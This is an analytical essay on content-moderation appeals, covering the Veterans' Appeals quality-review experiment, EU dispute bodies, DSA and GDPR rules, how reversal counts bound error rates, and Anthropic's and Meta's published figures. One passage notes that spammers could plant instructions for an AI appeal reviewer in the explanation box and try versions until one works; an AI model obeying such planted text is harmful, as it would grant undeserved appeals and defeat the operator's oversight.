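Some of the best evidence on whether a second look corrects errors comes from people checking other people's work. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had about 90 judges, who decided about 50,000 cases a year. Under a program that began in 1998, staff lawyers read a random sample of the judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct it before issuing the decision.

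The random selection created a natural experiment, which Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) analysed in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Between 5% and 10% of drafts received the extra review. Veterans who disagree with the Board can appeal to a federal court, which may remand the case (send it back for more work or a new decision). If the review had removed errors, fewer of the reviewed decisions should have been remanded. The researchers found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands, and their estimates were precise.

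They concluded that the program was probably ineffective by design. The program was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, and every error the lawyers recorded lowered that rate. The Board's performance measures affected its funding, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). Its staff counted errors very leniently, and for more than a decade the Board reported accuracy of 91% to 95%. Yet when veterans appealed decisions the lawyers had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them.

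Those accuracy rates also limited what the program could achieve. Lawyers who find fault with only 5 to 9 of every 100 drafts can improve at most that many, even if the judges follow every memo.

An accuracy rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In 2002, GAO calculated that the Board's accuracy for the previous fiscal year would have been 92% instead of 87% if the Board had not counted errors such as faulty formatting. Reviewers can also relax a standard under pressure while its official wording stays the same, as Ho, Marcus and Ray reported about one agency.

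A remand does not prove that the Board reached the wrong result. According to Curda, about three quarters of the reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanations, and the Board has argued that the court rarely reverses its decisions outright. Veterans also choose which decisions to appeal. For these reasons, the remand rate should not be treated as an error rate. However, they do not explain the experiment's result, because the reviewed and unreviewed decisions went to the same court.

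Ho, Marcus and Ray noted that the lawyers found errors about as often in decisions that nobody appealed as in decisions overall. Either veterans' appeals did little to single out flawed decisions, or the lenient count left out the flaws that mattered.

The Board's process still had similar weaknesses when GAO examined it in 2023. Reviewers looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable", and the team's chief and most of its members had to agree before they could send the judge a memo. The judge could ignore it, and nobody tracked whether judges corrected their drafts. The Board reported 91.9% accuracy for cases under its newer appeals process in fiscal year 2022. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back, at least in part, over 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

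The experiment tested a random check of human drafts, so its result does not apply directly to appeals against automated decisions. But the incentives are much the same when an operator sets a lenient standard for reversals and its managers benefit from a high accuracy figure.

### What outside reviewers found in the EU

Outside reviewers have less reason to protect a platform's accuracy figure. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the decision followed the platform's own policies, including any exceptions. It therefore looks for wrong actions in the sense used here and doesn't judge whether the rules are good. Its rulings took 65 days on average.

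Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026 and gives these results for cases in which its staff saw the content:

| Disputed decision | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removing content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspending an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Leaving reported content up | more than 2,100 | 63% |

These cases were a minority. If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default, and it did so in 7,378 cases, or 72% of all its decisions. The Centre labels these defaults "overturned" too. Counting them would raise its overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%, although nobody checked whether the platform was right in those cases.

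Most defaults concerned account suspensions. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but platforms usually did not provide the post that led to the suspension. Sometimes they said they could not find it, and sometimes they sent other information, such as the user's profile text. We can therefore infer very little from the 35% figure about the other suspensions. If the Centre reviewed 150 out of 5,000 and overturned about 52, the share of wrong suspensions among the 5,000 could be anywhere from 1% to 98%.

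The Centre sees only cases that a user cared enough to pursue and for which the platform supplied the content, and in many of them the platform had probably already rejected an internal appeal. Its result for removals therefore does not mean that platforms wrongly remove half of what they take down. Meta's audits suggest that about one removal in ten is wrong, and both figures could be correct. Agarwal and colleagues noted that the European Commission also reported a 52% overturn rate for closed cases across all such bodies in the first half of 2025, but the same kind of selection affects that number.

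Self-selected cases can still show particular mistakes. The Centre rejected 306 removals by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Unless its staff misread the rules, each was an error the platform had not corrected. In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta restored it.

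The cases can also suggest where to look for errors. The Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals under rules on restricted goods, compared with 111 of 229 under rules on nudity. Platforms may enforce the restricted-goods rules less accurately, or sellers may bring stronger cases because they have more to lose. A random audit of both categories could show which explanation is right.

### AI as the appeal reviewer

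AI could review far more appeals than people can, and within seconds. It could also be more consistent. Ho, Marcus and Ray described two judges in the same Social Security office who saw the same population of claimants, yet one granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. If a single model with fixed instructions reviewed the claims, the outcome would not depend on which judge received the file.

Meta reports that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than humans, so automated review of appeals might also be more accurate. But Meta's comparison covers moderation in general, while appeals include only cases where the user disputes the first decision. A system could do better than people on ordinary posts and worse on appeals. An operator could test this by giving the same past appeals to people and to the model, with the earlier outcomes hidden, and asking experts to settle any disagreements.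 No such test seems to be public.

A common objection to automated enforcement is that it understands context poorly. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) discusses the breast cancer post, which an Instagram classifier removed even though the image included the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. After Meta improved its detection of such signals, it sent 2,500 more items to human reviewers in one 30-day period instead of removing them automatically. A current model that can read the words on an image would probably avoid that mistake, so this objection has weakened. The Board's warning about uneven performance across languages is harder to dismiss without test results for each language.

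A stronger objection is that an AI reviewer may share the first system's errors. If Meta trained both on the same labels, the second could repeat the first's misreading of a rule, however capable it was. The operator might not notice because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, reversals fall and measured accuracy rises when the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all share a misreading. A separately trained model would help only to the extent that its training did not rely on the same mistaken judgments.

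Appeals also let users address the reviewer directly. Spammers could write instructions to the model in the explanation box and try thousands of versions until one worked.

One compromise is to let AI grant clearly valid appeals and send the rest to people. Wronged users would get faster answers, and software alone would never deny an appeal. However, wrongful reversals could increase, and human reviewers might start to assume that any appeal the AI had not granted was weak.

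### What EU law requires

Under Article 20(6) of the DSA, qualified staff must supervise decisions on appeals, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means", as quoted by Hannes Snellman. Read literally, this covers decisions to grant an appeal as well as to reject one, so even the compromise above would need some human involvement in the easy cases.

The article does not specify how much a person must do. Someone who reads the case and then considers an AI recommendation would clearly satisfy it. If an employee approves 500 recommendations at once without opening any of them, those decisions seem to rest only on automated means. Users have complained that Meta's appeals are automated, but a quick rejection alone does not prove that no person was involved.

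Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

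The two laws overlap because platforms may process personal data when they detect and remove illegal content, as the European Data Protection Board noted in guidelines that also cover complaint systems (EDPB, 2025). But they protect people in different situations. Article 20(6) applies to a complaint about a deleted comment, though the deletion would seldom be significant enough for Article 22. The GDPR also applies beyond online platforms, so it can protect a customer whose bank automatically blocks an account.

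Article 22 may soon change, because the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Mondaq, *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*). Mondaq's account does not list the DSA among the package's main areas. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argued that the proposal would weaken the test of whether an automated decision is necessary for a contract. A company might then be able to justify automation by designing a service that depends on it.

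The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). A week later, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

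## What reversals reveal about the error rate

An operator can count its reversals exactly but cannot determine its error rate from that count alone. The count also depends on how often people appeal incorrect and correct enforcement actions, and on how often reviewers reverse each kind.

### Counting appeals and reversals

Suppose a system takes *N* actions and a share *e* of them are wrong. People appeal a share *a_w* of the wrong actions and a share *a_r* of the right ones. Reviewers reverse a share *s* of the appealed wrong actions and, through error or leniency, a share *f* of the appealed right ones. If reviewers decide every appeal, the totals are:

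appeals = *N* × [*e* × *a_w* + (1 − *e*) × *a_r*]

reversals = *N* × [*e* × *a_w* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *a_r* × *f*]

The next table shows this calculation for a million actions with *e* = 5%, *a_w* = 10%, *a_r* = 2%, *s* = 80% and *f* = 2%. The overall appeal rate is 2.4%, which is lower than in the earlier sorting example and somewhat below Facebook's 3.5% for account terminations in the EU.

| | Wrong actions | Right actions | Total |
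|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 5,000 | 19,000 | 24,000 |
| Reversals | 4,000 | 380 | 4,380 |

The overturn rate is 4,380 ÷ 24,000, or 18%, and the reversal share is 4,380 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.44%. The true error rate is 5%, so the overturn rate is more than three times the true error rate and the reversal share is less than a tenth of it.

Now suppose the operator adds a form that puts off most people who broke the rules but nobody else, so that *a_r* falls from 2% to 0.5%. Reviewers receive 9,750 appeals and reverse 4,095 actions. The overturn rate rises to 42%, although the system makes as many mistakes as before. If the operator had added no form and the error rate had doubled to 10%, which means 50,000 more mistakes, the overturn rate would have risen only to 30%.

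The reversal share is a better measure in this comparison. It barely changes when the form is introduced (0.41%) and almost doubles when the errors double (0.84%). But if the operator moved the appeal button to an obscure menu and half of the wronged users gave up, the reversal share would drop to 0.24% and enforcement would appear to have improved.

### Selective verification

Statisticians call this problem selective verification. It occurs when the truth is known for only some cases, and those cases differ from the rest. In medicine, for example, doctors may order a biopsy mainly for patients whose first test was positive, so the biopsies provide little information about how many sick patients the test missed. In automated enforcement, reviewers establish the truth mostly for people who chose to appeal.

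An operator that knew *a_w* and *s* could correct for the selection by dividing the 4,000 justified reversals by 10% × 80%, which gives 50,000 wrong actions. But nobody observes *a_w*. If the operator guessed 20%, it would estimate 25,000 wrong actions, and if it guessed 5%, it would estimate 100,000.

Better data on the reviewers would not solve this. Suppose the operator has tested its reviewers and knows *s* and *f* precisely. From 24,000 appeals and 4,380 reversals, it can work out that 5,000 of the appeals concerned wrong actions. It still can't tell how many other wrong actions nobody appealed, and very different systems would produce the same two totals:

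| Error rate | Wrong actions appealed | Right actions appealed | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.9% | 24,000 | 4,380 |
| 5% | 10% | 2.0% | 24,000 | 4,380 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 24,000 | 4,380 |

Any error rate between 0.5% and 98.1% fits the reversal figures. The rate is 0.5% if every wronged person appealed, and 98.1% if everyone who broke the rules appealed. Common sense rules out the upper end, but the rate could still be 1% or 20%.

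### A lower bound on wrong actions

The reversals do show that some minimum number of actions were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues built their theoretical paper, which reports no data, on this point. Their result is that the number of reversals, *R*, cannot exceed the number of wrong actions, *F*, provided that:

- every reversal belongs to an action in the batch under study, such as all nudity removals in Italian in March;
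- the operator counts each action at most once;
- every reversal is a genuine concession, which means that the reviewer correctly found a mistake under the conditions described in the previous section.

Under these conditions, the reversed actions are a subset of the wrong ones, so *R* ≤ *F*. Reviewers sometimes break the last condition. If a share *ε* of the reversals are unjustified, the bound becomes *F* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R*. In the example, 380 of the 4,380 reversals were unjustified, so *ε* is 8.7% and at least 4,000 of the actions, or 0.4%, were wrong.

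This lower bound is correct but far below the real error rate of 5%, because it assumes nothing about who appeals. If fewer wronged people appeal, or reviewers reject more valid appeals, the bound falls further below the true rate, but it never rises above it. An incomplete count also gives a valid minimum, so an operator can check its reversals every morning while appeals are still arriving.

Rulings by the EU's outside dispute bodies don't weaken the bound either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that those bodies mostly review decisions a platform has upheld. When they disagree with the platform, their rulings add to the known mistakes but don't show how many of the platform's own reversals were unjustified.

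Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 show why the reversal share is the better starting point for a bound. These percentages are calculated from the removals, complaints and restorations that Meta listed for each rule:

| Rule | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Fraud and deception | 24% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 15% | 46% | 6.8% |
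| Spam | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |

Facebook restored the same share of removals under its cybersecurity and hateful conduct rules. Overturn rates make the cybersecurity removals look much less accurate because users contested hateful conduct removals about eight times as often and mostly lost.

The fraud figure is more worrying. If Meta restored the content because removing it was a mistake, and the removals happened in the same half-year as the restorations, at least one in eight fraud removals was wrong. The second condition is uncertain because Meta counts restorations by when they happen, not by when the content was removed.

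Meta's "automation overturn rate" avoids the problem with dates by counting how many of the items that software acted on between January and June were restored by the end of July. Leaving out later restorations can only make the figure too low, so it doesn't undermine a lower bound. However, the rate also includes restorations that nobody appealed for, which may have been made for reasons other than correcting an error.

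### Testing a declared error budget

A lower bound becomes more useful when an operator has declared an error budget, because the bound can then prove that the operator missed it. Agarwal and colleagues propose a test that needs only two counts and one division. If *D* is the number of actions in the batch and *b* is the budget, the operator has exceeded its budget when

(1 − *ε*) × *R* ÷ *D* > *b*

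In the paper's illustration, a platform with an error budget of 3% removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. It has conceded an error rate of at least 4.7%. Some of those reversals may have been goodwill or mistakes, but the budget allows only 30,000 wrong removals, so the platform is within it only if at least 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2%, were not genuine corrections. That would be a weak defense, because the company would be saying that it wrongly grants more than a third of its successful appeals.

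The test can also work before all the reversals have arrived. The platform would pass 30,000 reversals once about 64% of the eventual 47,000 had arrived, or once 20% had arrived if the total were going to be 150,000.

The budget has to be a promise about this batch, made before anyone saw the results. If 3% was a long-run average or an aspiration, 47,000 reversals show only that this batch was worse than that. Agarwal and colleagues also advise suspecting the records first, because an appeals log may include reversals of actions outside the batch. They consider this mismatch the most likely reason for an apparent breach in practice. It would itself be worth reporting, since the operator would be publishing an accuracy figure for a set of actions it can't identify.

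The test is weak when few people appeal, because a system could be several times over its error budget for years without failing it. In the running example, the true error rate of 5% is well over the 3% budget, but the 4,380 reversals are far below the 30,000 the budget allows. At least three quarters of the wronged users would have to appeal before genuine reversals exceeded that number. With only 10% of them appealing, as in the example, the error rate would have to exceed 37.5%.

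For this reason, the absence of a breach isn't evidence of quality. Sometimes a breach is impossible. If an operator allows appeals against only 2% of its actions, it can't reverse more than 2% of them, so it can't breach a 3% budget, however bad the system is. Agarwal and colleagues want operators to report such a batch as "uninformative" rather than as a pass, using a criterion they set before looking at the data.

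An operator can also bring its reversals back below the budget by granting fewer appeals, without correcting anything. A drop in reversals therefore needs an explanation before anyone treats it as progress.

### Comparing reversals with an audit

An operator without a budget might compare its reversals with a random audit instead. Suppose experts re-review 2,000 of the million actions and find 100 mistakes. The estimated error rate is 5%, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 6%, or 60,000 wrong actions. An alert seems sensible if genuine reversals exceed 60,000.

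Agarwal and colleagues built this check and then showed that it does not test enforcement quality. Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrong actions, so if they exceed the audit's upper limit, the true number of wrong actions does too. A properly calculated interval falls entirely below the true number at most 2.5% of the time, however good or bad the enforcement system is. Reversals above the limit therefore point to a faulty audit, faulty records or an unlucky audit sample.

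If the errors in the example doubled, the audit would find about 200 mistakes in its 2,000 actions, and its upper limit would rise to about 113,000. Reversals would rise only to 8,360, far below that limit. The alarm will never sound as long as the audit keeps measuring the decline in accuracy correctly.

The comparison is still useful as a check on the audit. If an audit put the wrong actions at no more than 10,000 and reviewers had genuinely reversed 47,000, the auditors probably sampled the wrong population or misread the rules. The reversals alone would establish an error rate of at least 4.7%. An operator that repeats the comparison for many languages and rules should expect some false alarms by chance. If each comparison has a 2.5% risk of a false alarm, 20 independent comparisons would produce at least one up to 40% of the time.

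The overlap between the audit and the appeals is an unreliable basis for estimating the total number of mistakes. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many fish in a later catch carry a mark. An operator could treat the audit as one catch and the appeals as the other, but the method assumes that being in the first catch does not make a fish more likely to be in the second. Blatant mistakes violate this assumption because auditors recognise them more easily and users contest them more readily.

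A hypothetical example shows how far off the estimate can be. An operator takes 50,000 wrong actions, of which 10,000 are blatant and 40,000 are subtle. It audits a tenth of all its actions, and the auditors recognise 90% of the blatant mistakes they see but only 30% of the subtle ones. Appeals reverse 30% of all the blatant mistakes and 3% of all the subtle ones. The audit finds 2,100 mistakes, appeals find 4,200, and about 306 appear in both. The capture-recapture formula gives 2,100 × 4,200 ÷ 306, or roughly 29,000 wrong actions instead of 50,000.

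The overlap between the audit and the reversed appeals would also usually be small. In the running example, an audit of 5,000 actions would include about 250 mistakes, and appeals would have reversed about 20 of them.

### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns. It detects violations with classifiers built from its own models, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), but does not say how many bans software imposes on its own. The figures below come from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of the company's Transparency Hub.

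| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

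Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold, while overturned bans grew 25-fold. The overturn rate, which had been around 3% through 2025, reached almost 11%. This is a large change, and several things could have caused it:

- A larger share of the bans may have been wrong.
- The mix of people who appealed may have changed. The steady appeal rate doesn't exclude this, because more wronged users and fewer rule-breakers could have appealed.
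- Reviewers may have become more lenient, or better at recognising mistakes.
- A single faulty classifier may have banned thousands of people whom Anthropic later restored together.
- More users may have supplied new evidence, such as proof that they live in a country where Anthropic offers its services.
- Some of the overturned bans may date from 2025, since Anthropic does not say whether it matches reversals to the period of the ban.

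Anthropic also widened its stated grounds for bans from its Usage Policy alone to include its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. But the wider list appeared in January 2026 alongside an overturn rate of 3.3%, so the new wording by itself doesn't explain the jump. Bans on the newer grounds could still have become much more common afterwards.

The formula shows how poorly the totals distinguish these causes. If reviewers reverse 80% of wrong bans and 2% of right ones, as in the running example, then the share of appeals that came from wrongly banned people rose from 1.6% to 11%, which would be alarming. But the overturn rate would be the same if that share had stayed at 1.6% and reviewers had started reversing 9.4% of right bans instead of 2% because they wanted to give more rule-breakers a second chance.

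If every reversal corrected a mistake and concerned a ban from the same half-year, at least 42,000 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were wrong. Nobody appealed about 11 million of the bans. If 1% of those were mistakes, another 110,000 accounts were wrongly banned, but the published counts don't make that figure any more or less likely than 10,000 or 500,000. The Transparency Hub gives no error budget or audited precision for bans. Either would help in estimating the error rate, as would a breakdown of reversals by reason.

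### Overturn rates across the EU

The EU has the largest public record of appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of 165 million contested decisions. Almost all moderation decisions, 99% in the first half of 2025, enforced the platforms' own terms rather than a law. To the extent that the reversals corrected mistakes, the original decisions were therefore mostly wrong actions in the sense used here.

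Averages of this kind conceal very different platforms. For the second half of 2025, the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiled the complaints that very large platforms reported and the shares that ended in a full or partial reversal:

| Service | Complaints | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
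| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

The blog goes too far in calling the reversal rate the closest thing in the DSA to "a self-graded error rate". SHEIN, an online fashion retailer and marketplace, reversed 93.5% of the decisions that people contested, but it did not wrongly remove that share of all the listings it acted on. Sellers with hopeless cases may not have contested the decisions, and some sellers may have won by sending a document that the marketplace had lacked, such as a safety certificate.

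A low overturn rate is just as ambiguous. Snapchat may enforce its rules accurately, or its reviewers may be reluctant to contradict the first decision. YouTube's low rate may also reflect a change in what Google counts.

According to the blog, the services that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, an overturn rate of 39.1%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report how they ended. If it rejected them all, the combined rate would be 28%, and if it granted them all, 56%.

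The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) prescribes reporting templates in which the total number of complaints covers decisions to leave reported content up as well as decisions to restrict it. A "reversal" can therefore mean that the platform removed a post it had first kept. The templates count the two kinds of complaint separately but combine their outcomes.

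### Complaints about content left up

The equivalent lower bound for missed violations comes from reported posts that the platform first left up but removed after the reporter asked for another review. Each of these posts was a missed violation if the second reviewer applied the same rule to the same evidence and was right, so the platform missed at least as many violations as there are posts that meet those conditions.

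In the first half of 2025, people in the EU filed 1,942,363 complaints with Facebook about ordinary content it had left up after a report, and Meta removed 190,252 items in response. Facebook had therefore missed at least that many violations, minus some duplicates and mistaken removals. The reporting template now has a field for new restrictions imposed after a complaint, so the same count should be available for other large services.

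A minimum number of misses also sets a maximum for recall, the share of all violations that the system caught. If *T* is the number of correct removals and *C* the number of confirmed misses, then

recall ≤ *T* ÷ (*T* + *C*)

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall was at most 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 87.7%, which is below a 95% target. In general, a platform has missed a 95% target once its confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of its removals.

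On Facebook, the 190,252 removals after complaints were only 0.8% of the 23.8 million removals. That puts the ceiling on recall at 99.2%, which barely constrains it. For the following half-year, Meta reported a recall of 52% for Facebook's automated tools. That figure covers a different period and only the software, but it suggests that such a ceiling can be far above the true recall. Complaints after a rejected report also reveal only a small part of the misses a platform could count. If the software passed a post and a reviewer removed it after the first report, the software had missed that post too.

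The ceiling can also be wrong, not just loose, if the operator leaves out some of its removals. Suppose one team removes violating posts with a classifier and another closes whole spam networks. If *T* included only the first team's removals, the calculation would make recall look worse than it was. A rule change can have a similar effect. If a platform permits some content it used to remove, its removals fall, and confirmed misses become a larger percentage of them even if it enforces the remaining rules as well as before.

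### What accuracy means under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Very large platforms must break these down by official EU language. Since July 2025, the reporting template has included accuracy, precision and recall, along with a description of how the platform calculated them. Many platforms had given no clear method for their statistics, as *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted, so this is an improvement.

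The European Commission did not define what makes an automated decision correct. The instructions circularly describe the accuracy figure as "the accuracy of the content moderation measures taken by automated means". A platform could therefore measure accuracy by having experts re-review a random sample, or by counting every removal as correct unless someone successfully appealed it.

In the running example, a perfect audit would put precision at 95%, but counting unreversed removals as correct would put it at 99.6%. The platform could raise the second figure by rejecting more appeals. Agarwal and colleagues note that appeals can never contradict an accuracy figure calculated from appeals. The appeals-based figure is also the easiest to produce, because the platform already has the records.

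Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first numbers that eight social media platforms reported under the new template. Some of them are:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
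| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's 100% accuracy is consistent with missing nearly half of all violations, because accuracy normally counts every innocent post left up as a success. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and the system removes 520 of them along with 22 innocent posts. Its precision is 96% and its recall is 52%, as on Facebook. Its accuracy is 99.95%, but a system that removed nothing would still have an accuracy of 99.9%.

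YouTube's recall for user content would mean that its software missed 99.85% of violations, but it seems more likely that Google calculated the number in an unusual way. Trujillo and colleagues noted the contrast with advertisements and questioned whether the metrics were comparable.

Facebook's precision of 96% is also higher than the figure from the company's own audits, which was just over 90% around the same time. Both figures could be correct, because the audits cover the whole world and include removals by people. But Meta had previously used the automation overturn rate as its indicator of accuracy under the DSA. That rate was 4.1% in the first half of 2025, and subtracting it from 100% gives about 96%. The match may be a coincidence, and only Meta's description of its method could show whether the 96% figure came from a sample or from restorations.

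It is hard to test a reported precision from outside. TikTok's reported precision of 97.6% implies that 2.4% of its automated removals were wrong. In the same half-year, TikTok reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative and, judging by the blog's figures, reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. That is a reversal share of 2.8%, which should be impossible if at most 2.4% of the actions were wrong.

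This contradiction does not prove that TikTok's precision was lower than it reported. As with an audit, it is better evidence about the records than about enforcement. The reversals include decisions made by people, decisions to leave content up and perhaps some actions from before July. The number of actions is also uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues found only 169.2 million by TikTok in the EU's public database, where platforms must file a statement of reasons for each restriction. With that denominator, the reversal share would be 4.2%.

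The language breakdown would help to locate errors, but it is incomplete. Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official languages, and X for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of content.

The larger gap is that the DSA does not require a platform to declare an error budget. It has to disclose how accurate its systems were, but it never has to say in advance how accurate they should be, so there is nothing for the reversals to contradict. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish precision and recall targets for defined categories of content before the period begins, and afterwards the reversals and confirmed misses for the same categories. (All three authors work for Meta, which would have to comply with such a rule.)

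They also raise objections to their own proposal. Separate targets for every rule, language and product would be a heavy burden, and small categories have too few cases to measure precision well. A platform could also redefine a category to make its target easier to meet.

The most serious objection is that a platform could declare a target so lax that it would always meet it. Agarwal and colleagues would require the platform to publish the target it uses internally to set goals. They add that a lax target would push more categories into the "uninformative" class, where anyone could see that the test had no chance of finding a breach. That might embarrass the platform, but it would not show how many of its actions were wrong.

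## From single reversals to repairs of the system

A reversal corrects one mistake but leaves its cause in place, so the system will repeat the mistake. Suppose a matching bank contains an innocent picture, and the system removes all 1,000 copies that users post each month. If users appeal 10% of these removals and reviewers reverse 80% of the appealed ones, appeals restore 80 copies a month and the other 920 stay down. Deleting the entry from the bank would prevent all 1,000 removals the following month, and it might take one employee a few minutes.

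### Tracing reversals to a cause

To make such a repair, the operator first has to link each reversal to whatever produced the action. The log therefore needs the rule, model version, threshold, language and, if the software matched a stored item, that item's entry in the bank. An operator that records only "removed, dangerous organisations" can't tell whether 200 reversals came from one bad entry or 200 unrelated misjudgments.

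The operator then groups the reversals by each of these fields and looks for groups that stand out. In the running example, reviewers reverse about 18% of appealed actions. If five people appeal removals caused by the same bank entry and all five win, luck is a poor explanation, because five independent appeals would all succeed only about 0.02% of the time (0.18⁵). Among 100,000 entries with five appeals each, luck alone would still produce about 19 such results. But a reviewer can recheck 19 pictures in less than an hour, so the operator can use a very sensitive alarm.

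A cluster doesn't establish the cause. A run of successful appeals in Hungarian could mean that the classifier handles Hungarian badly, that one team of reviewers missed a training session or that a news event prompted people to post unusual pictures. Someone has to read a sample of the cases to find out, because each cause needs a different repair:

| Cause | What the reversals share | Repair |
|---|---|---|
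| An innocent picture in a matching bank | The same bank entry | Delete the entry |
| A faulty software release | The same version and start date | Go back to the previous version |
| A classifier that is weak in one language | The same language and often the same rule | Add training examples or raise the threshold for that language |
| Reviewers who misread a rule | Little, because appeal reviewers may misread it too | Rewrite the guidance and retrain the reviewers |
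| Innocent and violating posts with similar scores | Nothing obvious | Build a better model or raise the threshold |

Reversals help most with the first two causes and least with the last two. Much of the steady error rate comes from overlapping scores, so an operator that traces every reversal to its cause will still make mistakes.

After fixing the cause, the operator can look for other people affected by the same error. If the cause was a bank entry, the operator can search the log to find every removal it caused. If the cause was a classifier and the operator has kept the removed content, it can run the repaired model on past removals, restore the posts that now score well below the threshold and send the doubtful ones to reviewers. It also has to cancel any strikes and account restrictions that resulted from the mistaken removals.

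This last step can help far more people than the appeals did. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 wrong actions in the running example have the same cause. If 10% of the people affected appeal and reviewers reverse 80% of the appealed actions, 800 people get their posts back. By tracing the cause, the platform could find and restore the other 9,200 posts.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US digital rights group, noted in a comment to the Oversight Board that Meta had reported restoring more than 413,000 pieces of content that a bug in its matching technology had flagged by mistake.

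### The Colombian police cartoon

According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, the software typically finds copies of a banked picture by converting it and other pictures into strings of characters, called perceptual hashes, and comparing them. The method tolerates small changes, such as a watermark or a rotation, but text written across the picture will probably prevent a match. The hashes don't reflect why someone posted the picture, so a news report and propaganda containing the same image get the same result.

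The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a cartoon that a Facebook user in Colombia posted in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. It was based on the crest of the National Police and showed three officers beating and kicking a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). The cartoon broke none of Meta's rules, but a reviewer mistakenly added it to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta's process for that type of bank requires two reviewers to agree, so either two people made the same mistake or the cartoon bypassed the check.

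Because banks can also scan older content, the software removed the user's post in January 2022, 16 months after it appeared. The user appealed, and a reviewer upheld the removal for a different reason, that the cartoon broke the rule on violence and incitement. Meta later acknowledged that both decisions were wrong.

Other people who had posted the same cartoon had more success, winning 210 of 215 appeals, or 98%. But the cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing copies while reviewers restored them one at a time.

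Meta had a system for detecting this problem, and the number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers around the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case, nobody at Meta had reviewed the cartoon or taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for judging the content about the alert.

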